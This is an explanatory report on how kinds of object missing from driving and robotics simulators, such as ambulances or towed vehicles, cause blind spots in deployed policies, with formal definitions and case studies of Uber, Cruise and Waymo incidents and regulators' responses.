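# Objects missing from simulators: how they cause failures after deployment and how to find them beforehand

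## What it means for a simulator to leave out a kind of object

A simulator is a program that produces artificial situations in which developers train or test a system in place of the real world. Developers of robots and self-driving cars depend on simulators because practice with real machines is slow, expensive and, on public roads, dangerous. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) add in their survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that simulated experiments repeat exactly, unlike real ones, and that modern hardware can run thousands of simulated robots at once.

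Training in a simulator produces a policy, a learned rule that maps the system's observations to actions. A common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the policy takes an action, the simulator returns the next situation and a reward (a number that scores the action), and the training program adjusts the policy to increase its reward over time. A driving policy might gain reward for progress along its route and lose it for collisions. The policy receives a state representation, a set of features that describe the situation, such as the position, speed and size of each nearby vehicle, rather than the whole simulated world. A designer can pick these features by hand, or a neural network can learn them from camera images during training.

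Suppose the simulated streets hold cars, vans, bicycles and pedestrians, but no ambulances. The policy learns to share the road with vans. After deployment, an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind the car, which should pull over and stop. The policy's input represents the ambulance only as a large white vehicle approaching from behind. The policy met this situation many times in training, and holding lane and speed always worked well, so it does the same now. This example is lightly adapted from *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), which points out that such a car drives on with full confidence because nothing in its training indicates the mismatch.

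In this report, a category is a kind of object or agent that requires its own response. Ambulances are a separate category from vans because other drivers must give way to them, but a difference in color does not put two vans in separate categories. An omission is a category that exists where the system will operate but is missing from the simulator. What counts as an omission therefore depends on where the system is used, so a lack of school buses in the simulator is not an omission for a truck that operates only in a container port.

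### How an omission differs from other faults

No simulator matches the world exactly, and roboticists call the mismatch the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues list dozens of causes, three of which are easy to mistake for omissions.

A simulator can have the wrong physical constants. A simulated van may weigh too little, or its tyres may grip better in rain than real tyres do, and a policy trained with those values will brake too late. These errors are common because friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure and drift as parts wear. A simulator can also make things look unrealistic. Many simulated cameras are idealised pinhole cameras without lens flare or the distortions of a real shutter, and a policy that learned to recognise vans through such a camera may fail to recognise one through a real lens. Finally, a simulator can include a kind of object but make it behave wrongly. Simulated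 people typically follow preset motion patterns with a few basic reactions, and a policy may learn to exploit this, for instance by relying on every pedestrian to stop at the kerb.

In all these cases the simulator has an entry for the thing, and the entry is inaccurate. An engineer can set the real van beside the simulated one, measure the difference and correct it. An omission offers nothing to set beside the real ambulance. The survey's own measure of error in a simulator's dynamics makes the point visible:

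$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim M_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a situation and $a$ an action, both sampled as they occur in the real environment $M_r$. $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $T_{\text{real}}$ give the probabilities of what happens next in the simulator and in reality, $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. The formula applies only if the simulator can represent $s$. If $s$ includes an ambulance, a simulator without ambulances either has no prediction or gives the one for a van. An engineer who measures the discrepancy by recreating simulated scenes on a test track will never sample such a situation.

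The survey has headings for battery voltage, worn parts and coarse geometry, but none for a missing kind of object. Its recipe for moving a policy from simulation to reality starts with designing a simulation that represents all variables relevant to the application. This step would prevent omissions only if the designer already knew all the relevant variables.

The line between omitting a category and simulating its behavior badly is not always clear. Suppose a simulated ambulance moves through traffic exactly as a van does, with no siren and no priority. The simulator contains an object called an ambulance, but a system trained there never has to respond to it differently from a van, so for training purposes the category is still missing.

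### Three levels at which a category can be missing

A kind of object can be missing from the simulator's list of objects, from the features the policy receives, or from the rules and rewards that determine how the policy should treat it. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a kind of object can be missing from one of these but present in another.

*CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, counted 16 animated vehicle models. CARLA's *Vehicle catalogue* now has 41, including two police cars, a fire engine and an ambulance. It has one bus, a Mitsubishi, but no school bus or tow truck. The ambulance's "base type" is van, and a separate field, "special type", marks it as an emergency vehicle. A script that populates the streets by base type alone will therefore not distinguish the ambulance from other vans. The developers added the "special type" field only in December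 2022, with three possible values (electric, emergency and taxi), and CARLA (2022) warned that some vehicles had no entry there.

Even when an object is on the list, the policy can respond to it only through its sensors and features. The 2017 version of CARLA offered a synthetic sensor that labelled every part of an image with one of 12 classes, and a single class, "vehicle", covered everything from hatchbacks to lorries. A policy that drives from those labels receives the same input for an ambulance as for a van of the same outline, however detailed the ambulance model is. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists 17 sensors, including cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder), but no microphone, so none of them can pick up a siren. A camera could pick up flashing lights, if the simulated ambulance flashes them, and the V2X sensor, which simulates radio messages between vehicles and their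 surroundings, could carry a warning in regions where real ambulances broadcast one. The real car can also lack the sensors it needs. In MIT CSAIL's account of the example, *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, the car lacks both the sensors and the training to tell a large white car from an ambulance with red flashing lights.

Aliasing occurs when two situations that need different actions look identical in the policy's state representation. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) uses the older name "perceptual aliasing". Because a policy responds the same way to identical inputs, it takes the wrong action in at least one of the two situations, and more training in the simulator cannot change that.

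Suppose the developers add an ambulance with a working siren and give the policy a feature that reads "siren on" or "siren off". If the reward still counts only progress and collisions, a policy that ignores the siren earns slightly more reward than one that yields, because pulling over takes time. Training will therefore teach the policy to ignore the siren. Similarly, a test that checks only for collisions will pass a car that blocks an ambulance for a mile. SUMO's *Emergency Vehicle Simulation* explains that the "emergency" vehicle class in this traffic simulator brings a default shape and size, along with permissions such as overtaking on the right or using lanes closed to ordinary traffic. These permissions apply only to the ambulance, so the developers still have to make the learning policy give way, through its own reward or a rule in its controller.

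Adding an ambulance's shape without its siren or other drivers' duty to yield fixes only the simulator's list of objects, and shapes are becoming easier to add. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (@MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced a tool that restyles the simulator's images, including vehicles, from a text prompt. A prompt might well make a van look like a convincing ambulance, but it would still drive like a van, with no siren and no duty for other drivers to yield.

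### Why randomising the settings does not help

Domain randomisation, a standard remedy for inaccurate simulators, varies what a simulator already represents but does not add missing kinds of object. Developers train the policy across many versions of the simulator, each with randomly drawn settings. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides these settings into visual ones, such as lighting, textures and backgrounds, and dynamic ones, such as masses and friction. Developers hope the policy will then handle the real world as one more variation, which is reasonable for differences in daylight or road grip. But the method, as *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes it, needs a prescribed set of parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, and keeps the reward constant. If none of the parameters represents ambulances, no version of the simulator contains one, and because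 the reward is constant, no version adds a duty to yield. The theory makes the same assumption. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) models the simulator as a set of worlds that differ in tunable parameters, and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) assumes that the real world belongs to such a set, which is false when a category is missing. Automatic versions of the method widen the ranges as the policy improves, but only for the parameters selected at the start, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* of a robotic hand that learned to turn a Rubik's cube this way. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) comes closer by randomising the objects themselves, varying the number, shape and position of extra items on a robot's table. But these items are deliberately irrelevant to the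 task, and the policy learns to disregard them, so adding ambulances in this way would teach a driving policy to ignore them when it should yield.

### The definition of a blind spot

The 2018 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which goes on to test a method for finding such errors in two simple games, turns the ambulance example into a formal definition. It begins with two sets. $S_{\text{real}}$ contains every state of the real world in full detail, and $S_{\text{sim}}$ contains every state that the policy can represent. Many real states map to one simulator state:

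$$\{s^{j}_{\text{real}}, \ldots, s^{k}_{\text{real}}\} \mapsto s^{i}_{\text{sim}}$$

The superscripts only number the states, and the arrow means that all the real states on the left look to the policy like the single state on the right. The learned policy is $\pi_{\text{sim}}$, so $\pi_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{sim}})$ is the action that it chooses in that state. An oracle, meaning a person or a better-equipped system that perceives the real state, judges the action. Its judgement is $A(s,a)$, which equals 0 if action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$ and 1 if it is not. The state $s_{\text{sim}}$ is a blind spot, in symbols $B(s_{\text{sim}}) = 1$, if

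$$\exists\, s_{\text{real}} \in S_{\text{real}} \ \text{ such that } \ A(s_{\text{real}}, \pi_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{sim}})) = 1$$

The sign $\exists$ means "there is at least one" and $\in$ means "belonging to". Taken literally, the formula allows $s_{\text{real}}$ to be any real state. The definition makes sense only if $s_{\text{real}}$ is restricted to the real states that map to $s_{\text{sim}}$, as in the explanation beneath the formula.

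Let $s_{\text{sim}}$ be "large white vehicle close behind, space to pull over", and let the policy's action be to hold lane and speed. Delivery vans, camper vans and ambulances with their sirens off all map to this state, and for each of them $A$ is 0. An ambulance with its siren on also maps to this state, but for it $A$ is 1. That one case makes the state a blind spot, even if the car meets a thousand delivery vans for every ambulance with its siren on.

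The definition of a blind spot therefore doesn't depend on how often it occurs, and it depends on the amount of harm only through the oracle's standard for acceptable actions. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues accepted any action whose value was within a chosen margin, $\delta$, of the best available action's value. A narrow margin counts trivial imperfections as blind spots, while a wide one leaves out serious errors, so a count of blind spots means little unless the reader knows which standard was used.

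A blind spot also differs from an omission in that it belongs to the policy rather than the simulator, and either can occur without the other. In the example, a policy that pulled over for every large white vehicle would have no blind spot, assuming the oracle accepts the delay, but its simulator would still lack ambulances. A policy can also have a blind spot when its simulator models ambulances fully, if the policy's features leave out the siren. Two situations that look identical to the policy are aliased only if they need different actions. The policy cannot tell delivery vans from camper vans either, but this does no harm because both need the same action.

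A policy can use past observations as well as the current one. *Physical AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey that shares its main title with the work of Gao and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that infers an object's weight by lifting it, which no single image reveals. Memory can also distinguish states that look alike at first, such as a van that keeps its distance and an ambulance that weaves between lanes. This works only if the past observations differ and training taught the policy to act on the difference, which training in a simulator without ambulances does not do.

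Ramakrishnan and colleagues study only blind spots that arise from missing features, but the definition also covers others. If the policy can register the siren but learned in training to drive on regardless, the state "siren behind" is a blind spot even though no aliasing is involved. The framework fits a policy that works from camera images less closely. A real ambulance with its lights flashing may produce features unlike those of any simulated scene. The policy then has no familiar state to map them to, and what the car does next depends on how the neural network extrapolates.

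## Failures in deployed systems and what they show

Companies that operate driverless vehicles rarely publish what their simulators contain. When one of their cars mishandles a school bus or a towed truck, outsiders can usually find out what the car did and what the company changed afterwards, but seldom whether the simulator lacked the object, contained a poor version of it, or contained a good version that nobody tested in the right situation. Most known failures therefore show a gap in the system as a whole without proving that its simulator lacked an object, though there are exceptions, the clearest of which involves a research car.

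### Road markings missing from CARLA's maps

In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2019), Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues trained policies in CARLA to steer a full-size passenger car from a single front camera. They trained the first policies on two of CARLA's built-in maps, Town1 and Town2, which have only double-line road markings. These policies did not respond to single lines in real-world footage. The researchers fixed the problem by adding their own maps with single lines.

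No commercial case offers as much evidence, because here the researchers knew what the simulator lacked, saw the policies fail on it, and removed the failure by adding what was missing. But they describe the episode in three sentences and give no figures. Their new maps also resembled the real test area in other ways, so something besides the single lines may have helped.

A single line is a modest example of a category, because the researchers expected the policies only to keep to their lane, not to follow other traffic rules, so single and double lines called for the same steering. But the policies failed to distinguish a single line from bare asphalt, which calls for different steering. They may have received the information they needed to do so. Osiński and colleagues describe a set-up in which a separate neural network, trained partly on real photographs, labels each part of the camera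 image as road, road marking or obstacle, and the policy receives these labels along with the image. If the first policies had the same input, single lines could have reached them as road markings, in which case the fault lay in what the policies had learned to do with them.

The simulator also contained no moving cars or pedestrians. The researchers knew this and accepted that a safety driver would have to intervene in real traffic, so they told the driver to take over in any potentially risky situation. Nobody had made a similar decision about single lines. A different fault came from the reward. On one simulated route the checkpoints were so far apart that a straight line between two of them cut across a kerb, and the policy earned reward for following that line. The researchers noticed only after the real car behaved in much the same way. Adding objects to the simulator would not have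 prevented this fault, because the kerb was already there.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from data that Uber supplied.

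Uber's system detected an object, classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and then predicted its path from its recorded movements and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of following the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the system predicted that it would stay where it was. Pedestrians had no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, but the system could still predict a crossing from their speed and direction if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the record of its movements.

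The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the classification switched repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. Each switch erased the record of her movements, so the system predicted that she would stand still or, when a label lasted long enough, travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. To guard against false alarms, the system then suppressed braking for one second. Afterwards it allowed only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could soften a collision but not prevent it. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second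 before the crash.

Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The missing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks cannot by itself explain the paths the system predicted for the woman, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would keep to their lanes and that unknown objects would stay put, but a person walking a bicycle across the road does neither. A system with no adequate entry for such a person would behave this way, though none of this evidence establishes what Uber's simulator contained.

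A designer who visited the test route could have learned to expect pedestrians on that road. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on a stretch of about 500 feet without sidewalks, though an event at a nearby business probably raised the number. The median already had four signs forbidding pedestrians to cross, which suggests that the city expected some to try.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes. This helps with any object whose classification keeps changing, whether or not a designer listed it. Uber also changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. It put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring the operators' attention in real time.

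A later collision with a pedestrian appears to have had a different cause. On January 23, 2026, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, struck a nine-year-old girl who ran across a street in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked SUV. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported Waymo's statement that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Federal investigators have not yet confirmed this account, but if it is right, the system could recognize a pedestrian and respond to her but had too little distance to stop.

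### Vehicles that move together

American manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in a Part 573 report, which they write themselves. For a driverless fleet, a "recall" usually means a software update to cars the company owns.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the robotaxi company Cruise describes a collision in San Francisco on March 23, 2023. An articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection, pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car perceived both sections at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. The software kept predicting that the front section would move forward and the rear would follow, although the rear was visibly slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the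 bus. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of January 12 and had updated all 300 affected vehicles by March 25.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car had recognised that the bus could bend, and that this led to the error because the software relied on the expected motion of the part it could no longer see over the actual motion of the part it could. Cruise's cars met such buses every day and had driven over a million miles without a driver, with no other collision of this kind. The company's later simulations indicated that a repeat was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, because the collision depended on the positions of both vehicles, the car's speed and when the bus slowed. Cruise does not state whether it could have simulated the situation before the crash, but even a simulator that contained articulated buses might have missed the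 fault if no test combined those details.

On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along the middle turn lane, towing a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes the defect to incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion when it stayed at an angle to the tow truck and did not follow in its track. Waymo updated the 444 affected vehicles between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024, and filed the recall in February after several discussions with NHTSA.

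The tow truck and the pickup are both ordinary vehicles, but the software mishandled the relation between them, in which the tow truck determined where the pickup went. A program that treated the pickup as an independent vehicle might expect it to drive off in the direction it pointed. Waymo does not disclose which motion its software predicted. However, it describes the defect as limited to vehicles towed at a persistent angle, which would be an odd restriction if the software could not handle towing at all. The software may have represented ordinary towing, in which the second vehicle follows the first, and lacked only towing at an angle.

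The second collision matters as much as the first. Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare, but both cars lacked the software update that later fixed the fault, so both could hit the same truck, one after the other. Two Amazon delivery drones also hit the same obstacle, a mobile crane near Tolleson, Arizona, on October 1, 2025. NTSB (2025) records no injuries, substantial damage to the aircraft and a battery fire. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, workers had put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning. The first drone struck it at 9:49, and the second struck while the crane's operator was still assessing the first impact. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reported that Amazon planned to fly again within days, with a procedural change to enhance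 visual inspections.

Any map made before that morning would not have shown the crane. An outdated map is a different problem from a simulator without cranes, because a system that can recognize cranes can still have an outdated map. The drones should still have detected the crane in flight, and the published facts do not establish why they failed to avoid it.

### School buses and two conflicting rules

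American drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around it. The car passed in front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation in October because of a media report. NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week.

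NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo's software includes features to keep a car from impeding "priority vehicles", which Waymo says include public buses and school buses. After stopping for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. These features existed before the failures, which Waymo dates to a software release of August 20, 2025. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software began to calculate that the car was impeding someone when it should have stayed still.

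By Waymo's account, school buses were on the list of vehicles not to impede, so two rules could apply to the same bus at the same moment, one to get out of its way and one to stay put. The first makes sense when a bus is about to pull out, and the second when children are crossing. The software let the first override the second, rather than misapplying a rule meant for city buses. Waymo's wording also covers a car that stops for a school bus and then moves because the rule for another priority vehicle takes precedence. In either case, the software had a category for school buses and, since the car had stopped or was stopping, had begun the correct response.

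To expose this fault, a test needed a school bus, a stop arm and something in the scene that led the software to calculate that its own vehicle was in the way. Checking that the simulator contained a school bus would have missed the fault, and so could a test with a bus and a stop arm on an empty road. The test also had to come after the change to the prediction software, because that change triggered a conflict between rules that had caused no known trouble before.

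The fix stopped the software from ranking the duty not to impede above the duty to remain stationary. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17, 2025. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Other incidents suggest that the explanation was incomplete. The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes in the autumn of 2025, and Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo in writing whether it would stop operating during the hours the district had requested. Waymo refused, according to Shepardson, who also reported that the district counted five incidents in November after a software update. Some of those may have involved cars that had not yet received the final version, but that cannot explain the later incidents. In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles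 over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

At least one of the later incidents happened differently. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was loading students in Austin with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance, whose staff can advise cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles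 also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied.

The question is evidence that the software had a category for a school bus with active signals but could not confirm that this bus belonged to it. The remote agent answered incorrectly. The NTSB has not determined the cause, so it is not yet known whether the agent had a poor view, misunderstood the question or made a simple mistake. Remote help is one of the safeguards for a system that may meet something unfamiliar, but here the vehicle had stopped correctly and the agent's answer led it to commit a violation.

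### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The system had a category for this hazard but responded to it wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this defect, which may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

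Water also shows how hard it can be to divide the world into categories. A shallow puddle and a deep flood can look the same on the surface, but slowing down is right for a puddle and dangerous for a flood. If the system cannot estimate depth, it cannot tell them apart, and adding floods to the simulator will not be enough.

Waymo had no software fix ready. On the day of the incident, it restricted where and when its cars could operate, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off roads with a high risk of flooding. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions were evidently not enough in some places.

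### Emergency scenes, closed freeways and the regulators' response

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless systems about what he called a clear pattern of interference with emergency services (NHTSA, 2026). The letter describes vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison denied that such scenes are rare "edge cases". He called the inability to detect and respond to them a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate.

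The letter names no company, gives no count, and does not separate failures to recognise a scene from failures to respond correctly, a distinction that matters for repairs. A simulator could easily lack flares or smoke. It could also include cones and flashing lights, which are common objects, without ever arranging them as a blocked street with firefighters at work. Simulators may also lack hand gestures. In one Austin emergency reported by the Austin Chronicle, police and firefighters tried for several minutes to direct Waymo cars by hand while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the responders contacted remote assistance.

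Morrison asked to meet the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, says the agency had begun work on national performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. Developers could not immediately use either to decide which scenes to test.

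California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took stronger action after Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones on freeways, a problem that had already led to a recall in June 2026. In its filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes: the cars put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first would be a conflict between rules, as with the school buses, and the second a failure of recognition. NHTSA said the interim remedy was to restrict freeway driving while Waymo developed software to detect and avoid these zones.

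Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On November 5, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars during a traffic break, in which police hold back all the traffic behind them. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. CBS News reported that the DMV would consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

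Like the towed pickup, the traffic break involved familiar things whose meaning depended on how they were arranged. Police cars and slow traffic are both common, but in this arrangement drivers are expected to understand them as an instruction that neither gives alone. Waymo's system may have failed to represent that instruction, but Waymo has not published a cause for the traffic-break incident, and it may be something else.

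### How often such failures occur

The city of Austin keeps a public record of incidents involving driverless cars, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and disregarded police directions. The record listed 230 incidents from 2023 to early March 2026, according to the Texas Tribune (2026), and 248 when the Austin Chronicle reported on it. The Dallas Observer (2026) counted 31 incidents for 2026 at the time it wrote, two of which involved school bus stop arms.

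We cannot calculate a failure rate for any category from these totals. To estimate how often a car mishandles a school bus, we would need to know how often it met one with its stop arm out, and the city's record contains only reported incidents. The total also mixes many kinds of fault, most of which need not involve a missing category. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, city staff compile the record from other departments and residents' service requests, do not validate the reports, and may miss events. A Texas Tribune comparison gives some idea of how many, since the city recorded two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, while the newspaper counted just under two dozen in federal figures.

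Driverless cars had few collisions of any sort compared with the 15,872 vehicle crashes in the surrounding county that year, but the comparison does not adjust for there being far fewer driverless cars. Waymo makes the stronger claim that its own fleet has 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

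Even if these figures are accurate, they leave out most of the failures described above. The school bus violations behind the 2025 recall involved no collisions, and Waymo says the November incidents on Route 101 did not either, so a crash rate would not include them. Waymo's record is a good argument for keeping the cars on the road while engineers repair a fault, but it does little to help them find one. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimates that Waymo's record of school bus violations may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and does not give the calculation, so it shows only that a fleet can have a low crash rate and a high rate of one particular violation.

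### Limits of incident reports as evidence

Companies write their own recall reports. The form has a field for the cause, but Cruise and Waymo left it blank or marked it "not reported" in all four filings on the articulated bus, the towed pickup, the school buses and the flooded road. Their explanations appear instead in the defect descriptions, which are often precise about the software's behavior but do not mention what the simulator contained or which tests the software passed before release. Independent investigations are more detailed but rare. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only two completed cases in April 2026, the Tempe crash and a 2017 crash involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas, with two more in progress.

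Some incidents are also more likely to be reported than others. Koopman points out that the school bus reports come mainly from Austin because the buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses. A city without such cameras might have just as many violations but record none. The same bias affects comparisons between categories of incident, since no cameras are installed specifically to record encounters with trucks towed at an angle.

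Koopman also asks whether the school bus fault had existed for years or arose in the autumn of 2025. Waymo's filing suggests that the August release introduced it. If so, the more than 100 million miles the fleet had driven by July 2025 are weak evidence about the later software, because the fleet drove most of them on software without the fault. If the fault was older, Waymo either failed to notice it or failed to act. The incidents after the remedy may have a different cause.

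Outsiders could tell failures caused by missing objects from other failures if companies published, for each software release, the kinds of object in the simulator and the tests that used them. Osiński and colleagues could name the two maps and the missing type of line, but in the case of the towed pickup, only Waymo can say whether its simulator in December 2023 contained a vehicle towed backwards at an angle.

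## Why a policy cannot see the gap in its own training data

Engineers cannot reliably find what their simulator lacks by training a policy and checking where its confidence is low. They calculate both the policy and its confidence from the training data, and nothing in those data shows that something is missing.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Two imaginary worlds are identical except that only one has ambulances. In the other, the sick travel by taxi. Developers in both worlds write the same simulator, with cars, vans, bicycles and pedestrians, and run the same training program in it.

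The simulator generates situations from its own code, so any given set of training data is equally probable in both worlds. If $D$ stands for the data, $W_1$ for the world with ambulances and $W_0$ for the world without them, then

$$P(D\mid W_1) = P(D\mid W_0)$$

The training program computes the policy from $D$ and some random numbers. Any measure of confidence is likewise a function $c(D, x)$ of the training data and the current observation $x$. For the observation "large white vehicle close behind", it therefore has the same value in both worlds. High confidence in holding lane and speed is justified only in the world without ambulances. No formula for $c$ can distinguish the two worlds, because its inputs are the same in both.

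Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising odds in the light of evidence, leads to the same place:

$$\frac{P(W_1\mid D)}{P(W_0\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid W_1)}{P(D\mid W_0)}\cdot\frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_0)} = \frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_0)}$$

Training in a simulator without ambulances gives a driving policy no evidence about whether they exist on real roads, and another billion simulated miles would add none. Designers could give the policy low confidence in every situation, including encounters with ambulances, but the car would then hardly ever move.

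The argument is limited in three ways. It assumes that the developers make the same choices in both worlds, whereas a real designer who has heard sirens all her life may add a microphone. It also assumes that all the training data come from the simulator. Finally, it compares confidence at the same observation $x$, but a real ambulance may produce an observation that no simulated vehicle produced. A detector might then flag the ambulance, which no detector could do if the observation were identical to a van's.

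### The cost of treating an ambulance as a van

Suppose the policy's observation is identical for ambulances and vans, and a large white vehicle close behind is an ambulance on a call with probability $p$. Driving on incurs a penalty of 100 if the vehicle is an ambulance on a call and 0 otherwise. Pulling over always incurs a penalty of 1 for the lost time. The policy has to take the same action for both vehicles, so its expected penalty per meeting is $100p$ if it drives on and 1 if it pulls over. Driving on has the lower expected penalty whenever $p$ is below 0.01.

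At $p = 0.002$, or two ambulances in every thousand such vehicles, driving on has an expected loss of 0.2 per encounter. Even a policy trained on perfect real-world data, with ambulances in their true proportion, would therefore drive on and fail at every ambulance. A policy that could distinguish ambulances from the other vehicles would pull over only for ambulances, with an expected loss of 0.002, a hundredth as much.

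The policy trained on real data estimates a 99.8 percent chance that driving on is harmless, and driving on is harmless 99.8 percent of the time. Because the estimate matches the actual frequency, it is calibrated, and the policy would pass a calibration test. A policy trained in a simulator without ambulances estimates the penalty for driving on at 0 when it should be 0.2, but correcting that number would not change what the policy does.

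A heavier penalty only replaces one failure with another. If the penalty for driving on in front of an ambulance is 1,000, pulling over becomes the better choice once $p$ exceeds 0.001. The car then pulls over for all thousand large white vehicles to yield to two of them, and its total penalty is 500 times that of a policy that can tell which two are ambulances. Ramakrishnan and colleagues likewise warn that updating a policy on states it cannot tell apart can be costly and dangerous. They prefer to leave the policy unchanged and train a separate model to predict where the policy needs help.

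### How novelty detectors work and where they fail

A real ambulance often looks different from anything in the simulator. Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, is meant to catch such cases by flagging inputs that differ from the training data.

The simplest detectors reuse a classifier, a network trained to sort images into a fixed set of classes. The classifier assigns each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A common score is the largest of them:

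$$s(x) = \max_k\, p(y = k \mid x)$$

The detector flags the image if $s(x)$ falls below a threshold. Other detectors use the classifier's features, the internal numbers from which it computes these probabilities. They flag an image if its features are far from the average of every training class. They often measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little.

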